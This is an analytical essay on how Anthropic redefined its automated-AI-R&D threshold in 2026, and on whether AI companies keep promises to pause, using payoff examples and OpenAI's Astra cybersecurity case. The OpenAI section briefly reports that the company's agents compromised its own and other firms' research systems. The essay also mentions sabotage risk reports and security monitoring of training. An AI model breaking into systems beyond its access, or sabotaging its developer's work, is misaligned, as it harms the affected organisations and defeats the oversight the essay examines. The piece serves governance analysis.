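Anthropic wrote in a post, quoted by the news site SOFX, that when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 it already knew that later models would be close to the lower of the two 2025 levels. On 10 February 2026 it announced that the next model, Opus 4.6, had not crossed that level, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore also published a report on whether the model might sabotage the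 company's work. If the model had crossed the level, the policy would have required something close to this report, a written case that identified the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a single threshold based on the work of large, top-tier research teams. A model that could do a junior researcher's job would no longer meet it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, described Opus 4.6 as "far from being able to fully automate" the work and rated the risk from automated R&D as very low. Within a month, Anthropic had gone from struggling to rule out that the model had crossed the old threshold to calling it far from the new one. The two statements are compatible, because the first was about junior researchers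 and the second about everything a research programme needs, but anyone who followed only the verdicts would have thought the danger had receded.

The rewrite also shifted the burden of proof. Since 2024 Anthropic had required itself to show that its models were sufficiently far from each threshold. Under version 3.0, a model crosses this threshold when Anthropic determines that it has, so doubt now counts in the company's favour rather than against it.

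METR reviewed the report's section on automated R&D that spring and agreed that the risk was very low, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). The reviewers distrusted answers to the kind of survey Anthropic had used and thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

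In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled an ambiguity that readers had noticed in the threshold. "Compress two years into one" could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it meant the pace. Anthropic called the update minor on its website, but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold in the changelog. The choice of pace over productivity mattered because the median respondent in Anthropic's poll the month before had estimated a fourfold gain in output, so on the productivity reading the company might already have crossed the threshold. Even if staff had overestimated their gain by a factor of two, their output would still have doubled, which would have been enough.

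Five days after that update, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores, and its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the risk of harmful autonomous action as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### The July 2026 test

Anthropic can now reach the threshold in two ways. One is by having models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. If the staff cost $1 million a day, models that could do all their work for $5 million a day would count, even if nobody lost a job.

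The other is an acceleration that probably comes from automation. Anthropic must observe or expect improvement in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or chips, must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

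To double the rate of progress, a developer has to make two years' worth of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power grows 3× in a year and training methods become 3× as efficient, so the effective scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9×. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81×, which the developer would have to achieve in one year. Doubling the yearly scaleup to 18× would be only about 1.3 years' worth of ordinary progress.

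Automated research mainly improves the methods, since it can't quickly produce more chips. If computing power still grows 3×, the methods must become 81/3 = 27× as efficient, which is three years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. So in this example, AI has to triple the pace of research on methods to double the pace of overall progress. Researchers may have to become more than three times as productive, because, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its speed.

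Small differences in the rate also make large differences in the scaleup. With the example's baseline, METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace would mean a scaleup of about 65× a year, and its range of 1.5 to 2.8 would mean 27× to about 470×.

### When AI only keeps progress going

The July revision also settled how to treat a case where AI maintains a rate of progress that would otherwise have fallen. Suppose the supply of chips stops growing, so that better methods alone would give a scaleup of 3× a year, but AI tools make the methods improve 9× instead. The overall rate is still 9× a year, as it was before, but AI has doubled it compared with what it would have been, because two years at 3× also give 9×.

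Under the April wording, this case would have met the requirement for a doubling, though Anthropic could still have argued that no further acceleration would follow. Under the July wording, it clearly doesn't count, because progress would have to reach 81×. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, progress will most likely continue at the same pace.

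That is a reasonable argument if the danger is speed. Using the fastest past rate also makes the test easier to check, because that rate is at least partly on record, while nobody can directly observe how fast progress would have been without AI. The exclusion is harder to defend if the danger is that people lose track of the work. In the example, AI accounts for half the year's progress, measured in years of improvement, and Anthropic could depend on it that heavily without crossing the threshold. If the supply of chips then began growing 3× a year again, the scaleup would rise to 27×, or one and a half times the old pace, and still be below the threshold.

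### From "not met" to "met"

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the period up to 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. It found that the company had not met the threshold, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. One reason was that Anthropic's clearest tests had stopped registering improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated R&D from very low to low.

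Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes at length from the document, which includes a test of how close a model is to replacing the research staff. The test asks the model to find the root cause of problems that people at Anthropic have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview can do reliably. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate a full substitute. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. The newer Mythos scored lower than the older one, so differences of a few points probably don't mean much, but all three scores were well below 85%.

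The evidence on pace was less clear. The Mythos models were several months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's index of capabilities, but the company did not think AI assistance had caused the jump. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated R&D but was not broadly slowing its development.

Anthropic also explained in August that it regards a doubling as a possible early warning of the danger it worries about most, a scaleup of between a thousandfold and ten billionfold within a year. On the policy's 9× baseline, that would be between 3 and 10.5 years of progress in a single year. Even so, the threshold is a much later signal than the entry-level test was.

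By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it might soon meet the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it wrote that the new model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended its share prospectus to announce that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research. The policy had allowed a judgment based on expected progress since April, when Anthropic began counting progress that it "observe[s] or expect[s]".

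Anthropic had planned several safeguards for this point, including ambitious security research, complete logs of all critical AI development, systematic checks for misalignment, and a method of finding jailbreaks that outperforms its paid outside testers. It had launched the security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the jailbreak method as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. The logging looked less advanced in August, when monitoring still missed some employees and some work on highly sensitive computers.

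Mowshowitz objects that such measures protect mainly against theft and misuse, and do little about the concentration of power or the speed of progress. None of the planned safeguards limits the speed of the research. The policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its announcement on future models, so it isn't clear that this requirement applies yet.

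### Did Anthropic move the line?

The timing of these changes is the main reason for suspicion. Anthropic dropped the entry-level test two weeks after admitting it could barely rule out that the threshold had been crossed. It rejected the productivity reading a few weeks after its own staff estimated a gain large enough to meet it. In July, it added another comparison and began requiring that the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, rather than that it "could". A month earlier, Fortune had described Anthropic as worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares.

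The change of baseline may have raised the threshold considerably, because progress had already sped up in spring 2024. If the pace before then is 1 and the pace after is 1.8, the February threshold was 2 and the July threshold is 3.6. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the later pace is about 3.4, well above the February threshold and just below the July one. These measures aren't strictly comparable, and the February wording also required that a model be able to produce the acceleration. Still, Anthropic would probably have had to declare the threshold crossed sooner if it had kept the February wording.

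The February wording had a flaw, though, because it compared progress with 2018–2024. If progress had already almost doubled without much automation, as the same numbers show, Anthropic could mistake other improvements for the effects of automated research. The productivity reading had a similar weakness, because researchers can produce far more and still be held up waiting for chips or for one another. Even the entry-level test was open to this objection, since a company might automate every junior task and find that its senior staff could direct only a little more work than before.

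Anthropic has also been unusually open about the changes. It keeps the old versions online, with marked-up comparisons for the recent ones, and in the July changelog it acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This openness makes it unlikely that the company was trying to hide a retreat. The February rewrite also still addressed the risk behind the entry-level test. Anthropic had explained in 2025 that its concern at that level was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, and version 3.0 gave sabotage its own threshold.

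In November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic declared the threshold met, although it had good commercial reasons to keep quiet. It could have pointed to the uncertain verdict on Mythos 5.2 and waited. The declaration is evidence against the idea that the company would keep redefining the threshold to avoid reaching it. That evidence is weaker because leaving a known risk out of a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, and because the policy by then no longer committed Anthropic to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Twenty days after the declaration, the company paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But holding back a release doesn't slow the research that the threshold is about.

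Some critics care more about the goal than the wording. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI development, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, a complaint that a stable definition would not have answered. Mowshowitz finds the new wording harder to parse but acceptable, and objects instead to the habit of changing it. He expects that when a model technically crosses a line but seems harmless, its developer will change the line or find a reason to ignore the crossing. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, but wants a much higher bar for changing them when a crossing is near.

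The July exclusion looks like a genuine correction, since Anthropic explained the case it had in mind and gave a reason that makes sense on its own. The February change looks worse because, even if the entry-level test measured acceleration poorly, Anthropic could have kept it as an early signal with lighter safeguards. Just after removing that threshold, Anthropic wrote in the new policy that adding "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds might be sensible, but it had not added any by December.

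A capability's value can also influence its threshold without anyone acting in bad faith. People look hardest for flaws in a rule when it is about to restrict them, so they notice where it is too strict and can overlook for years where it is too lax. Most of Anthropic's corrections made the threshold harder to cross. The clearest exception was the April decision to count expected progress, which was the provision Anthropic relied on in November.

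### What would tell the two explanations apart

Anthropic's internal records would help most. The board approves each change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, so there should be dated drafts and records of discussions. If staff raised the July problem before anyone had estimated how close the company was to the threshold, that would support the view that they were correcting a mistake. If they raised it only after an estimate showed that the company was likely to cross the threshold, suspicion would be more reasonable, although the correction could still be right.

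An outside reviewer could also apply all five wordings to every model from Opus 4.5 to Mythos 5.2 to see how many months, if any, each revision gained the company. There is already a hint about the entry-level test, because Mowshowitz gathers from the August report that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers thought Claude might be able to replace junior employees within several months. If models passed that test and research hardly sped up, the test was a bad measure of acceleration. But if they passed it shortly before the acceleration that METR found, it was the kind of early warning a safety policy needs, and Anthropic dropped it just as it was becoming useful.

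Future changes will also be informative. Anthropic could bring back an earlier threshold, or correct a flaw that makes the present one too hard to cross, as promptly as it corrected other flaws. It could also apply each new definition only to models whose training begins after it publishes the change. It could then still fix a bad measure, but the old definition would apply to any model already close to the threshold.

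## Can a company be believed when it promises to stop?

When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI R&D, its policy did not require it to pause. The company had removed its promise to do so in February of that year. Economists and strategists have long studied when people can rely on such promises, and they think it depends mostly on what the promiser would lose by breaking them.

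### Why a sincere promise can fail

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on bargaining and nuclear strategy, gave an example of a promise that can't be believed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises to keep quiet. Once free, however, the victim will have no reason to keep the promise, and because both of them know this, the promise doesn't help either of them. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper something he could use to punish the victim for talking, such as evidence that the victim has committed a crime. For the same reason, he thought a company benefits from being open to lawsuits, since nobody would lend to a firm that no court could force to pay.

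Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found the same problem in government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants more inventions promises inventors patents. Once the inventions exist, it could do more good by letting everyone copy them. The government may have been sincere and its aims may not have changed, but the plan that was best beforehand no longer is. Economists call this time inconsistency. Inventors who expect the government to break its promise will invent less, so Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are hard to change, rather than case-by-case decisions.

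A promise to stop AI development has the same weakness. In 2023 a company could gain the trust of regulators and recruits by promising to pause at some distant level of capability, while giving up almost nothing. By the time a model reaches that level, the company has already benefited from the promise, and pausing has become expensive. The problem is worse when the dangerous capability is also an economic goal, because the progress that brings a model to the threshold also makes it more valuable.

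### What it costs to keep a promise

Suppose that breaking a safety promise would cost a company $2 billion in lost customers, staff and trust. When one of its models becomes good enough at biology that the promise requires filters, the company pays the $100 million to build and run them. Later, a model becomes able to automate much of the company's research, and the promise requires the company not to use that model for six months, which would cost $10 billion. A company that cared only about money would break the promise unless the penalty for doing so rose above $10 billion.

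Now suppose the penalty for breaking the promise is $15 billion, but a rival may carry on while the company waits. If the rival does, the company loses $20 billion in future business on top of the $10 billion that stopping already costs. If there is a 50% chance of this, stopping costs $20 billion on average, so the company breaks its promise. It would keep the promise only if the chance were below 25%.

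Outsiders may also fail to notice a broken promise. If *p* is the chance that they notice, *B* the penalty if they do, *V* the value lost by stopping, *q* the chance that the rival carries on and *L* the extra loss if it does, the company keeps its promise when

*p* × *B* > *V* + *q* × *L*

The table gives the figures in billions of dollars.

| Case | Expected cost of breaking | Expected cost of keeping | Result |
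|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for biology | 2 | 0.1 | Keeps |
| Pause in automated research | 2 | 10 | Breaks |
| Same pause, larger penalty | 15 | 10 | Keeps |
| Larger penalty, even chance that a rival carries on | 15 | 20 | Breaks |
| Larger penalty, no rival, even chance that outsiders notice | 7.5 | 10 | Breaks |

A rival can also reduce the penalty, because people are more forgiving of a company that broke its promise to avoid being overtaken. If that excuse cut the penalty from $15 billion to $12 billion, the company would keep its promise only if the chance of the rival carrying on were below 10%.

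These numbers are invented, but people in the industry describe the same pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any company from slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all held back, but each does better by going ahead whatever the others do.

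The example leaves out conscience. A company's leaders might keep a ruinous promise because they believe in it, or because they fear the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. But if they also care a good deal about money, companies should tend to keep promises that cost little and to soften or abandon those that cost a lot, especially when they have close rivals.

### The promise Anthropic kept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), had to resist persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from criminals, terrorists and most other attackers. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below this threshold, it had to act as though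 the model had crossed it.

Anthropic activated the safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, though it had no strong argument that the risk was high either. It could easily have used that doubt as an excuse to do nothing. Nine months later it was still unsure, even though it had supported a large laboratory trial, partly because such studies take so long that better models appear before they finish.

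The safeguards required Anthropic to develop new classifiers, which are programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. It also expected roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on the security standard. But it could keep selling the model, because the classifiers blocked only a small part of what customers wanted. Anthropic later called the costs reasonable.

Anthropic also made the security standard easier to meet that same month. Version 2.2 excluded theft by employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that handle the weights. Before then, the only insiders the standard had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Anthropic's reason for the change was sensible, though the timing was convenient for the company. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely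 to get through a jailbreak than through theft.

If the safeguards had not been ready and no temporary measure had been good enough, the policy would have required Anthropic to withdraw the model or even delete its weights. Anthropic never had to do either, so although the episode is good evidence that it would pay for safeguards to keep a promise, it is little evidence of whether the company would have stopped.

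### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In the same policy, Anthropic promised a pause if a model needed the stronger security before the company had put it in place. During the pause, it would not train other models of equal or greater ability. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, the policy required at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights, but Anthropic had not worked out the details of that standard.

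In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise. Its main reason, given in the new policy, was that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Economists call this a collective action problem: a group would benefit if everyone acted, but no member gains by acting alone. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

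Anthropic had other reasons too. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but its test results were too ambiguous for that, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also thought a company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It quoted a study by RAND, a research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining future safeguards so weakly that it was sure to meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

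This is close to what the payoff example predicts. The pause would have applied to one of the most valuable capabilities the company could have, for an unknown length of time, while rivals caught up. Anthropic gave up the promise shortly before it was likely to matter. But the argument about rivals also has merit. If they would carry on with weaker safeguards, a pause by the most careful company could badly hurt that company and make the world little safer, or even less safe.

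The old promise was also weaker than many people thought, because it had an escape clause, whose history Williams and Freund trace in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it let Anthropic lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to admit how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate them. Anthropic used to start with strong requirements that it could weaken if rivals were careless, but under the new policy it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind.

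Williams and Freund also note that the old promise gave a company a reason not to admit it had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pause. Anthropic's later conduct is consistent with this. It declared the threshold met in November, nine months after it had removed the pause. A severe consequence may therefore make measurement less honest, unless someone other than the company does it.

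### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced its old promise to pause with three promises about competitors, which appear in an appendix to its current policy. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D.

| Situation | Trigger | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
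| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

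The first two promises are easier to believe than the old one because they apply when stopping would cost Anthropic least. If it is far ahead, a rival is unlikely to overtake it during a delay, and if every rival is careful, none gains an unfair advantage. In both cases, the chance of losing the extra $20 billion in the payoff example is low.

The promises may also seldom apply. In a close race, Anthropic has no clear lead, and a single careless competitor is enough to release it from the second promise. That is also when people would most want someone to slow down. Anthropic's November declaration was based on models it expects to build, which may satisfy the first half of the first trigger. The second half looks much harder, since OpenAI is openly pursuing the same capability. Anthropic would judge the evidence itself, and it warns that it will often know too little about its competitors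 to be sure.

The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly in such a race. Suppose Anthropic decides that AI systems across the industry pose a high risk, but continues partly because its own models add little to that risk. It must compare its safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the small size of its own contribution plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the three promises don't cover.

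### Had people relied on the old promise?

Critics object that Anthropic benefited from a promise and then withdrew it. Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people relied on the promise and that breaking it will make future agreements between companies and governments harder. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who once told a sceptic that the policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to break it. Habryka believes this impression helped Anthropic by making work there more acceptable to people who feared AI.

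The company's defenders reply that the policy always allowed for changes. Hubinger says he was describing where the lines were, not promising they would never move. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks binding commitments are dangerous when nobody knows enough to choose them well, because a company may end up bound to something that helps no one. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

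The reply explains why Anthropic was free to change its policy, but it doesn't really answer the complaint about reliance, because someone who took a job or gave political support because of the promise can't take that back. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the promise was binding. Still, they prefer an open withdrawal to a promise that the company would not have kept. Even Habryka, who wants the company held to account, calls the old policy unworkable and agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Withdrawing the promise may have been the best choice left by 2026, but it is still a good reason to trust the company's next unconditional promise less.

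### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI still promises to halt at the Critical level, but it too announced, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so under the framework, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

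This clause is stricter than Anthropic's old one because OpenAI has to wait until a rival has acted, whereas Anthropic's applied as soon as a rival was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI also has to stay more protective than the rival, but if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still meet that condition, though it would then have trouble showing that the overall risk had not increased. A third company could point to OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify weakening its own, and the standard could fall a little with each adjustment.

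OpenAI also decides for itself whether the conditions hold. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can reject them or decide without them. A committee of the board can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### What OpenAI did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised its research systems and those of other companies. On 20 July the company shut down the service that its models used to run code during training, then restored it with many more restrictions. The two-week training pause, which also followed the incident, covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful work. This pause is weak evidence about whether a company would keep a promise to stop, because nothing in the framework required a pause after a security incident, and a company whose own systems are under attack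 has an obvious interest in stopping.

The restrictions on Astra are better evidence, because a threshold triggered them. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It slowed the model's development and moved it into more secure research environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. OpenAI had informed the White House voluntarily. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as a kept promise. He wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

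OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in mid-August many Astra projects were still waiting to move to the secure environments. The company restarted its large training run on 28 August, three weeks after the Astra announcement. Some smaller experiments were still on hold in September.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to the letter. The framework required a halt until adequate safeguards were specified, but some Astra training continued in August under stricter controls. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached it first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was still working on the new version. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its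 safeguards were good enough for release, so officially the company never had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. In its favour, OpenAI had imposed restrictions weeks earlier based on preliminary evidence, and it did not use either announcement to cite a rival's conduct as a reason to continue.

### Stopping a model without slowing the research

OpenAI also published figures on how it allocated its computing power. In the week after 7 August, the amount it gave to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed fell by a further 59.2%. The amount it gave to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

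These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the computing power. If the total was 100 units before the restrictions, Astra-class models' use fell from about 25 units to 10, while other models' use rose from about 75 to 87. The total fell by only about 2%. Researchers told the company that they had found other uses for the chips.

A company can therefore keep its promise to stop a model while research as a whole hardly slows. That may be enough when the danger comes from the model itself. Astra was dangerous because of what it could do to other people's computers, and running it less and in safer surroundings directly reduced that danger. Stopping one model would not be enough for automated AI R&D, where the danger is the pace of progress. Researchers could use a slightly weaker model to run experiments for the next generation, and the company could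 still truthfully report that it had stopped work on the model that crossed the threshold.

But computing power is only a rough measure of progress. If a unit spent on another model contributed half as much to progress as a unit spent on Astra, the same shift would have slowed progress by about 14% rather than 2%. The figures also cover only one week, and Astra's use had already fallen before that week began. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power that Astra used went to testing security and safety improvements, so some of the later decline may have affected safety work too.

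OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of AI should consider what companies do with the computing power that new controls free up. A promise to slow research would need to cover this. It could limit the total computing power used to develop more capable models, or require the company to use the freed computing power for safety research. The company would give up much more by keeping either promise than by keeping a promise about one model, so by the reasoning of the payoff example, either would be harder to believe.

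### How far can anyone trust this pattern?

Anthropic kept a promise about biology that was fairly cheap to keep, and withdrew one about automated research that was expensive to keep. OpenAI kept most of a promise about cybersecurity, at a cost in between. In November it also declared that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for self-improvement, where its framework requires only strong security. The pattern fits the theory, but it is based on just four decisions by two companies, and other explanations fit it too.

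Some thresholds are easier to measure than others. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits and found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, which left little room for argument. Biology tests are less conclusive, but Anthropic could at least run them. For automated research, it had to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. A company might keep its promises on hacking and biology because the trigger is clear, and drop the one on automated research because nobody can agree when it applies. The most valuable capability is also the hardest to measure, so these cases can't show whether a company drops a promise because the threshold is unclear or because the capability is valuable.

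The available safeguards also differ, since no filter can remove the danger of research going too fast. The motives are uncertain even in the clearest case. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Still, OpenAI might have been less strict with Astra if the incident hadn't happened.

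Almost all the evidence comes from the companies. They ran most of the tests, decided what the results meant and chose what to publish. If a company's model crossed a threshold and the company said nothing, the record would not show it, which makes promises look more reliable than they are. A better test would be a promise to halt at a valuable capability, where outsiders can easily measure the capability and check whether the company halted.

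### How to make breaking a promise more expensive

Outside verification raises the chance that someone notices a broken promise. In the payoff example, a $15 billion penalty amounts to an expected penalty of only $3 billion if outsiders have a one-in-five chance of noticing, but $12 billion if they have a four-in-five chance. When there is no rival, the $12 billion expected penalty outweighs the $10 billion cost of pausing. OpenAI's figures suggest that inspectors would need a log of computing power by model and purpose to check whether a company had paused a model and whether the work had moved elsewhere.

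Williams and Freund say that in most cases Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". The company commissions a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its policy's procedures, but this does not examine whether its decisions were right. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report when the policy does not otherwise require one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements. But they have 30 days to comment, so the company may act before they report, and they can't order it to stop.

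Laws can raise the penalty for breaking such a promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a ten-thousandth of the cost of the pause in the example. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to continue developing a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. However, developers write the criteria for what is acceptable, which weakens what otherwise looks like a legally backed promise to stop.

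A company can also change its promise before the law applies to it. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify important changes to its framework, but does not forbid them. The strongest promises may not be covered by the law at all, because companies keep their legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. A law would bind companies more firmly if it let them apply a weakened framework only to models whose training began after the change.

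Companies could bind themselves more tightly, as Schelling's victim did. A developer could deposit several billion dollars with a third party and lose the money if independent inspectors found that it had broken its promise. Or it could give a body outside its management the power to order a halt, much as many governments have given control of interest rates to independent central banks, partly because of the problem that Kydland and Prescott described. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive normally has the main say over whether a model goes ahead, subject to the board.

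The penalty companies face now is damage to their reputation, and it seems modest. Because of its withdrawal, Anthropic lost the trust of some of the people who follow AI safety most closely, but four months later it was worth almost $1 trillion. It might have been worth even more otherwise, though there is little sign that customers or investors minded. The risk of losing trust also deters a company most when it expects to need that trust again. A company that believes automated research will soon put it permanently ahead may not care much about trust in later years.

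Schelling's remedy was to divide a large promise into small ones. A company facing a $2 billion penalty for breaking its promise would not keep a promise to pause for six months if the pause cost $10 billion. If it promised one month at a time, each month would cost about $1.7 billion, so it would have a reason to keep each promise, provided that outsiders could check every month and each breach carried the full penalty. The promise would still fail if a rival used those months to get ahead.

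OpenAI has already made a very small promise of this kind. If its monitoring system detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. These pauses cause little disruption and may be needed many times, so within a year an inspector could learn more about whether OpenAI stops when it said it would than from a single major pause that may never happen.

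## What happened when fast computers were under export control?

Companies that promise to stop at a capability threshold mostly set the threshold themselves. When the United States restricted exports of fast computers, the government set the limit, congressional auditors examined changes to it, and sellers who broke the rules faced prosecution. The limit still rose almost a thousandfold between 1991 and 2002.

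Fast computers helped people design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines, so the United States tried to keep them from its enemies. It also wanted Cray, IBM and other American makers to sell as many as possible. From 1949 it coordinated its export controls with its allies, and until the mid-1980s exporters needed approval for nearly every computer they sold to a communist country. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly obtained and used a Western supercomputer during the Cold War.

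Supercomputers were easy to keep track of because they cost tens of millions of dollars, needed special power and cooling, and depended on the maker's engineers. Personal computers sold in the millions through many shops, and in January 1985 the government stopped controlling the first of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Officials then had to decide how to distinguish supercomputers from ordinary computers.

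### A limit measured in MTOPS

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the other main producer, agreed to jointly control about ten named machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a single number, "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Officials calculated it from the hardware's specifications, using how many operations each processor could do in a second and how long the numbers were. An operation on 32-bit numbers counted two-thirds as much as one on 64-bit numbers. The formula then combined the processors' scores at a discount, so a Cray C90 with 16 processors scored 21,125 MTOPS, about 8% less than 16 times the 1,437 MTOPS of a single processor. The measure was easy to use and hard to dispute because nobody had to run the computer, but it only roughly indicated how fast a machine would solve a real problem.

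From January 1996 the limit depended on which of four tiers a buyer's country was in. Exports to the 28 countries in tier 1, mostly in Western Europe, needed no licence. Exports to the 106 in tier 2, such as South Korea and Brazil, needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. The 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel, faced stricter limits. Those in tier 4, including Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. The table shows how the limit changed for China and Russia, with the reason officials gave for each change or the event behind it.

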